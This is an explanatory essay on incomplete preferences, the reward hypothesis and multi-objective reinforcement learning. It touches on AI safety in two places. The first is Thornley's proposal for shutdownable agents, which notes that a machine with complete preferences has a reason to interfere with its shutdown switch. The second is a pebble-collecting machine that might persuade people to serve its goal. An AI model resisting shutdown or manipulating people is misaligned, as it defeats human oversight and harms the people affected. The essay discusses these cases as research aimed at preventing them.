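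Writers on artificial intelligence often cite theorems to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or waste something it values. Thornley also argues that these theorems don't show this. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem take completeness as an axiom and don't mention waste. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated rules, but it assumes that the agent can already rank the results in each state of the world. So none of them proves that an agent with incomplete preferences must end up with a dominated result. A critic replies that the theorems are still relevant to whether agents are coherent, and that completeness seems reasonable. The critic challenges Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb.

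Thornley is right about what the theorems prove. The hyperplane theorem also allows gaps in an agent's preferences, because the weights it assigns to the agent's efficient plans can change from one set of options to the next.

### Whether the gaps close

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to get rid of them. It treats the agent as a committee that accepts a trade only if every member wants it. In its example, Wentworth and Lorell are the committee and have to share a pizza. These are some of their utilities.

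| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree to give up these vetoes. If one of the two swaps is offered more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide whether to drop each veto, with probabilities that keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same.

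Suppose that in 100 evenings John would veto 30 changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto 60 changes from anchovy to pepperoni. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/2. On average, 30 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 30 others change from anchovy to pepperoni. The overall effect is 30 more pepperoni pizzas and 30 fewer mushroom ones, which both want. After the lottery, the committee has more complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences will tend to commit itself, or change itself, until it maximizes a single utility function.

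Thornley replies that the veto causes the problem. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows it will be offered pepperoni later will accept anchovy as a step toward it. Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni for anchovy, accepting anchovy now amounts to accepting a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni, which the agent can compare with keeping its mushroom pizza.

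He accepts that a planner might give complete preferences to an agent that can't plan for itself, but the benefit depends on which offers the planner expects. In one possible situation, an agent that keeps A misses a later chance to get A+. In another, an agent that chooses B misses a later chance to get an improved B. If the two situations are equally likely, an agent that always chooses A, always chooses B or chooses at random will miss the improved option half the time. If their probabilities are 60% and 40%, the best fixed choice still misses it 40% of the time.

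Another worry is that the memory rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that has exchanged A+ for B must refuse A from then on, just as if it preferred B to A. Each option it turns down adds a restriction like this, so after enough choices the agent may act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley concedes that the agent's preferences move in this direction, but says they become complete only if it meets a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

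Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) examines the worry. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, resembles Thornley's. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan it could have foreseen to be worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. He argues that if the agent knows how its choices might unfold, the options it couldn't rank stay unranked. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may pick either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay.

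When an agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, the rule can close some gaps in its ranking, but Petersen's results limit how many. Suppose someone can rank law careers against each other and musical careers against each other, but never a law career against a musical one. Once she turns down a career, the rule stops her from later taking a worse one of the same type, but it never makes her choose between the best law career and the best musical career.

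This guarantee assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if X can be compared with Y, and Y with Z, then X can be compared with Z. The agent with weights from 1/4 to 3/4 doesn't meet this condition, because it prefers (4.2, 2.2) to both A and B but can't rank A against B. Most people's gaps are probably like this, because a good enough law career would beat the clarinet career. A more general result of Petersen's still applies to these gaps. The agent's choice stays open among options that it can't rank against each other and that nothing beats.

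Wentworth objects that an agent that selects a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences has filled in the gaps in its preferences all at once. Petersen answers that choices don't reveal preferences so easily. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may choose B today and A+ the next time it faces the same offer. It therefore can't strictly prefer B to A+, and it can't be indifferent between them if it is equally willing to choose A or B when A+ is absent.

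Petersen's answer works when the agent meets the same problem repeatedly. If we treat the agent's whole life as one long problem, Wentworth is right that its behaviour after choosing a plan can look exactly like that of an agent with complete preferences. The gaps in its preferences explain why it could have chosen a different plan and why it would not have paid to swap one for the other.

### Permission and prediction

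Wentworth and Thornley care about this willingness to give something up because Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build machines that don't resist being switched off. A machine with complete preferences will usually prefer some shutdown times to others, so it has a reason to interfere with the switch. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have preferences only between histories of the same length. He proves that, given some other conditions, such a machine maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He argues that it could be useful and would still let people shut it down.

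Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. It doesn't rule out an agent with gaps in its preferences, which could be irrational by his standard and still work perfectly well. He and Bradley disagree about whether rationality permits such gaps, as do Raz, Chang and Broome in their different ways. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue that incomplete preferences are so common in ordinary life that decision theory should offer guidance to people who have them instead of declaring them irrational. That is a reason to extend the theory, but it doesn't prove that the gaps are rational, because mistakes are common in ordinary life too.

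Wentworth and Lorell predict that commitments, training or competition will push agents towards complete preferences. They could be right even if rationality permits gaps in preferences, so testing the prediction requires evidence about how agents develop and what they choose. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This fits the prediction, but it is little evidence about machines deliberately trained to have gaps.

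It is hard to test whether people have options they cannot rank. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* compares models with and without completeness on data from three existing choice experiments. It shows that dropping completeness makes it computationally hard to check whether someone's choices fit the model, and that the check may even require infinitely many observations. If the clarinettist chooses law, we can't tell from that choice whether she preferred it, was indifferent or had no ranking. We would learn more by seeing whether an extra £500 for the clarinet career would have changed her choice.

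## Whether one reward signal can express several objectives

Gaps are rare in the goals of learning machines, because designers usually express everything a machine should achieve as a single number. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine repeatedly observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a *reward*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted. The machine searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a hiker who is looking for a stream and whose reward might rise as the hiker gets closer to the water.

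In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. If the hypothesis is true, a machine that should be safe, fast and economical needs only one reward signal.

### Adding up the rewards

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued that we can understand intelligence as serving the maximization of reward. They replied to the objection that an intelligent agent has many objectives by saying that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

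One reward signal can express a weighted sum of several objectives, because weighted rewards add up to weighted returns. If a machine's reward at each step is twice its safety score plus its speed score, its return is twice its total safety plus its total speed. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, object that weighted combinations limit the solutions an agent can find. These are the same limits we saw with the hyperplane theorem. No weights select a policy that lies in a dent in the frontier, and even the right weights may leave the policy a designer wants tied with others.

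A single reward can combine objectives in ways other than a weighted sum. For example, a designer could reward the product of two scores, or give a reward at the end of the run that depends on both totals. We therefore need to know which goals no single reward can express.

### Five axioms for one reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from a designer's preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history lists what the machine observed and did. If these preferences satisfy the four VNM axioms, they have a utility function, and the designer can express them by rewarding each step with the amount by which it changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the designer may need to remember the entire history to calculate each reward.

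Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on what is happening now, such as the current state and action. This requires a fifth axiom. Each step t must have a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that putting t in front of any two histories A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t):

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

(The formal version compares lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose utilities.) To find the reward, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Then

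u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is the recursive form of the discounted sum, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Conversely, any preferences for maximizing such a sum satisfy all five axioms.

The axioms don't limit how many objectives a designer can have. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A Markov reward can express the designer's preferences about all three if those preferences satisfy the axioms.

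Some reasonable preferences depend on what happened earlier. Suppose one late trip in a day does the taxi company 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and three do 9, because customers forgive an occasional delay. The first late trip then adds 1, the second 3 and the third 5, so a reward that depends only on the current trip can't represent the harm. But if the state includes the number of late trips so far, the designer can set the rewards at −1, −3 and −5, and the machine again maximizes a sum of Markov rewards.

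### What a memory can fix

Adding history to the state in this way solves some of the problems that critics have raised, but not all of them.

| Goal | Condition it breaks | Does adding history help? |
|---|---|---|
| Do a different job in each of two rooms | fifth axiom | yes |
| Combine objectives with different discount factors | fifth axiom | yes |
| Get a high average return with little variance | fifth axiom and independence | for the best policy, but not the whole ranking |
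| Keep an average above a minimum level | independence and continuity | no |
| Have a certain policy for situations that never arise | only histories matter | no |

The goals in the first and last rows come from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers tasks specified in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. Assuming an environment with finitely many states and deterministic policies, it proves that each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving across a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

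Another of their examples is like a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall. It can mop or vacuum in each room, and Alice accepts either policy that does a different job in each room. With a Markov reward, a policy's return is one amount for its job in the kitchen plus another for its job in the hall. Together, the two acceptable policies do each job once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

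The task breaks the fifth axiom because the better job for the hall depends on what the robot did in the kitchen. If the state records the robot's last job, Alice can reward it for switching. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards for later work, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that a 2022 follow-up solved the problem by expanding the state.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A fast algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But the designer needs to know which environment the agent will act in, because a task can have a suitable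 reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

The policies in the last row of the table differ only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward, even one with memory, can distinguish them, because they produce identical histories. This matters little for the reward hypothesis. If Alice cares what Bob would do in a fire, she presumably thinks there might be one, and then policies that differ in how he responds lead to different lotteries over histories.

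The variance example is more serious. A machine receives 0 or 1 by coin toss, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. Suppose its designer ranks policies by the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, which scores 1, the best possible score. The machine must remember the first result to follow this policy, and if the state includes that result, the designer can reward the right choice.

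*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats this as a failure of the fifth axiom that a larger state can repair. That is correct for the best policy, but the full ranking also breaks independence. The designer prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, so independence requires them to prefer a coin toss between 1 and 2 to a certain 1, but they prefer the certain 1. No reward can reproduce that ranking, whatever the machine remembers, because the expected return from a coin toss is the average of the expected returns from its two outcomes. For the same reason, no reward can reproduce a ranking that sets minimum levels for averages.

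According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Miura proved in 2022 that a vector of Markov rewards can express strictly more than a single Markov reward. For the cleaning robot, one reward could count mopping and another vacuuming, with each required to reach half the number of jobs. Among policies that never randomize, only the two acceptable ones would meet both requirements. This extra expressiveness always comes from breaking at least one of the five axioms, so a designer who accepts all five needs only one reward, except when using several avoids storing history.

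Hamidi and Deacon reject the reward hypothesis for living things, but they agree that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance depends on the situation, the state can include the situation. Their objections concern minimum levels and completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared. They argue that evolution produces organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that no fact determines which is better. This seems to be a point about comparing species, though, and a grasshopper could still have a complete ranking of its own possible lives.

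### Where to apply the utility

Suppose a designer wants a machine to balance two objectives, and measures balance with a non-linear utility function such as the lower of the two scores. The designer still has to decide whether to apply the function to the scores at each step, the totals for each run, or the average totals over many runs. A weighted sum ranks policies the same way in all three cases, but with other functions the rankings may differ.

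For example, an agent could follow one of three policies in a two-day run. The steady policy scores (3, 3) each day. The alternating policy scores (8, 0) on the first day and (0, 8) on the second. Under the third policy, a coin toss at the start decides whether the agent scores (10, 0) on both days or (0, 10) on both days.

| Policy | Lower score each day, added up | Lower total for the run, averaged over runs | Lower of the average totals |
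|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Alternating | 0 | **8** | 8 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | **10** |

Each way of applying the function selects a different policy. The last two columns repeat the earlier contrast between balance in results and balance in prospects. The new choice is whether an agent that wants balance within each run also wants it every day.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give examples of when to apply a utility function to each step, to the total from one run, or to the average over many runs. A car's collisions should be judged at each step, because many light bumps are not equivalent to one violent crash. A patient who will have a course of treatment only once cares about the total from that one run. A company that edits thousands of videos a day can use the average.

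A single reward can express the first two. A utility of each step's scores is already a reward. To express a utility of the run's totals, the state has to include the totals so far, and the reward is the change in their utility. A single reward generally can't express the third, because the third violates independence, as minimum levels for averages do.

Some problems involve more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues imagine a firm with three workers and three daily tasks that expose people to a toxin, which can do harm within a day at a large dose or over a month at smaller doses. Skilled workers absorb less, so without random variation the daily doses are as follows.

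| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility function scores each worker between 0 and 1. The score is close to 1 for low doses, falls to 0.5 at 25 a day or 400 a month, and approaches 0 for high doses. Machines were trained to schedule 30 days of work.

- With the daily function, the machine left each worker on the task that matched their skill, with the most skilled worker on the most toxic task.
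- With the monthly function applied to each run, it rotated the workers so that each received around 400.
- With the monthly function applied to averages, it rotated workers 1 and 2 and gave up on protecting worker 3.
- With a product of all three measures, it put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often.

Daily and monthly harm do differ, since matching tasks to skill keeps everyone's dose below 25 a day but gives worker 1 about 525 over the month. The difference between the second and third schedules is less convincing. If every worker receives exactly 400, the monthly scores add up to 1.5. Leaving worker 3 on task 1 all month, with worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 3, gives a total of almost 2. Because monthly totals vary little from run to run, this holds whether the function is applied to each run or to the average. The rotation in the second schedule therefore can't be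 the best policy by its own measure. Each case used a different learning algorithm, which may explain why training produced that rotation.

A non-linear function can also be harsher than its designer intends. In the example, the monthly score is nearly flat for very high doses, so once worker 3 is far over the limit, a further dose barely lowers the score. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm needs more workers or better protection.

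### Agents that avoid large losses

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a milder relative of the worst-objective rule. Their agent transforms its score x on each objective and adds up the results. The transformation is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The agent applies the function to its estimate of each objective's future total. A score of 3 contributes about 1.4, while a score of −3 contributes about −19, so the agent puts a high priority on avoiding a large loss on any objective. It still always gains something from doing better.

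In the first experiment, agents moved around four small grids, each with its own task. One reward favored finishing quickly, and another penalized disturbing the surroundings. In the first task, agents had to carry bottles without leaving broken ones behind. In the second, they could take a shortcut through doors that they ought to close. In the third, they could get past a box by pushing it into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it. The fourth task used unbreakable bottles. A separate score, hidden from the agents, subtracted points for lasting damage. Each agent trained for 5,000 runs and then completed 100 more, and the experimenters repeated this 100 times.

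The table gives the average hidden scores after training. The threshold rule first brings the disturbance score up to a minimum level and then maximizes speed. The last column gives the scores for a plain sum with the speed reward at a hundredth of its original weight.

| Task | Equal-weight sum | Threshold rule | Soft maximin | Sum with less weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | **36.0** | **36.0** | **36.0** |
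| Doors | 25.0 | **43.0** | **43.0** | **43.0** |
| Box | −4.0 | **40.0** | 4.4 | **40.0** |
| Unbreakable bottles | **43.7** | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The soft-maximin agent did much better than the equal-weight sum on two tasks, but fell far short of the threshold rule on the box task. With less weight on speed, the plain sum matched the threshold rule on all four tasks. So a single weighted reward with the right weights was enough for these tasks, without a non-linear function.

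The better argument for soft maximin is that a designer may not know the right weights in advance. Soft maximin reduces the need to choose good weights but doesn't remove it. When the experimenters made the speed reward a hundred times larger, the soft-maximin agent still scored 36 with breakable bottles and 43 with doors, while the agent using the plain sum scored about 16 and 25. But when they made the disturbance penalty a hundred times smaller, the soft-maximin agent scored only 7 with breakable bottles.

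It also learned faster than the threshold rule on three tasks. With breakable bottles, it averaged 6.5 during training, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule. The agent using the threshold rule ignored speed while it was still learning to avoid breakages, and it sometimes stopped making progress because every route to the goal seemed too risky.

In another experiment, agents needed food and drink and could also collect gold. Smith and colleagues compared their soft-maximin agent with an earlier agent whose utility levels off for positive scores, so that it gains very little from any objective that is already doing well. When gold was worth 1.6 a step, the soft-maximin agent collected it on about 258 of the last 5,000 steps, and the earlier agent on 40. The soft-maximin agent had slightly less food and drink. When gold was worth 0.1, the soft-maximin agent didn't collect significantly more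 of it than the earlier agent.

### Learning from teachers who disagree

These experiments gave the agents a reward for each objective. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to learn the rewards from teachers who want different things. Each teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. From these choices, the agent learns a separate reward for each teacher. It then trains six policies, each of which maximizes a different weighted sum of these rewards.

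The main tests used two simulated teachers in four environments: a lunar lander, a hopping robot, a running robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. In the lunar lander tests, one teacher's reward favored precise landings and the other's favored saving fuel. The researchers ran each method five times and scored it on the teachers' true rewards, which the agents never received. Agents made little progress when trained on a single reward learned from both teachers' choices, or on the average of two separately learned rewards.

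This comparison favours LEMUR because each teacher's score comes from whichever of its six policies suits that teacher best, while a single policy has to compromise between two teachers. A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also produces six policies but trains one model on every teacher's choices. The researchers measured each method's *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that its policies dominate. With the hopping robot, LEMUR scored 3.67 million and PbMORL scored 2.27 million. In the other three environments, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

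The researchers also acted as teachers, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under half an hour. Adikari and colleagues report that one resulting policy balanced the two styles, but they present this only as a sign that the method can work with people.

Each of LEMUR's six policies maximizes a single reward, so a weighted reward could select any policy that the machine can follow after learning the teachers' rewards separately. Learning them separately lets people choose the weights after seeing what the different policies do.

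### Keeping the objectives separate

Vamplew and colleagues argue that vector rewards are the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. This is true of the information the machine receives. But once a designer uses a function to combine each run's scores into one number, the machine maximizes the expected value of that number, however many rewards went into it.

The vector is still worth keeping because the single number loses information. Suppose a machine's reward is twice its safety score plus its speed score. A policy that scores 9 for safety and 0 for speed gets a total of 18, and so does one that scores 6 for each, so the total doesn't show which policy produced it. If the machine's owners later decide that speed should count double instead, the first policy is worth 9 and the second is worth 18. A machine that kept the separate scores can rank its existing policies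 under the new weights without measuring them again.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a machine that would learn good policies for many possible utility functions and select one, perhaps with feedback from its users. An overseer would then review the results and the machine's explanation of its choice, and change the utility function or the objectives if necessary. Silver and colleagues thought that a machine with one reward could develop the ability to handle several objectives by itself. Vamplew and colleagues consider it more practical to build that ability in, and they expect designers to find several rewards easier to specify than one reward that covers everything.

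Vamplew and colleagues are especially worried by an example that Silver and his colleagues give in *Reward is Enough*, in which a machine gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to make tools and to persuade people to collect pebbles for it. They compare it to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips without limit. Separate rewards would make it easier to notice that the designer had forgotten an objective, but the designer would still have to add it. With one reward for pebbles and another for saving energy, the machine would still ignore the people who live by the beach.
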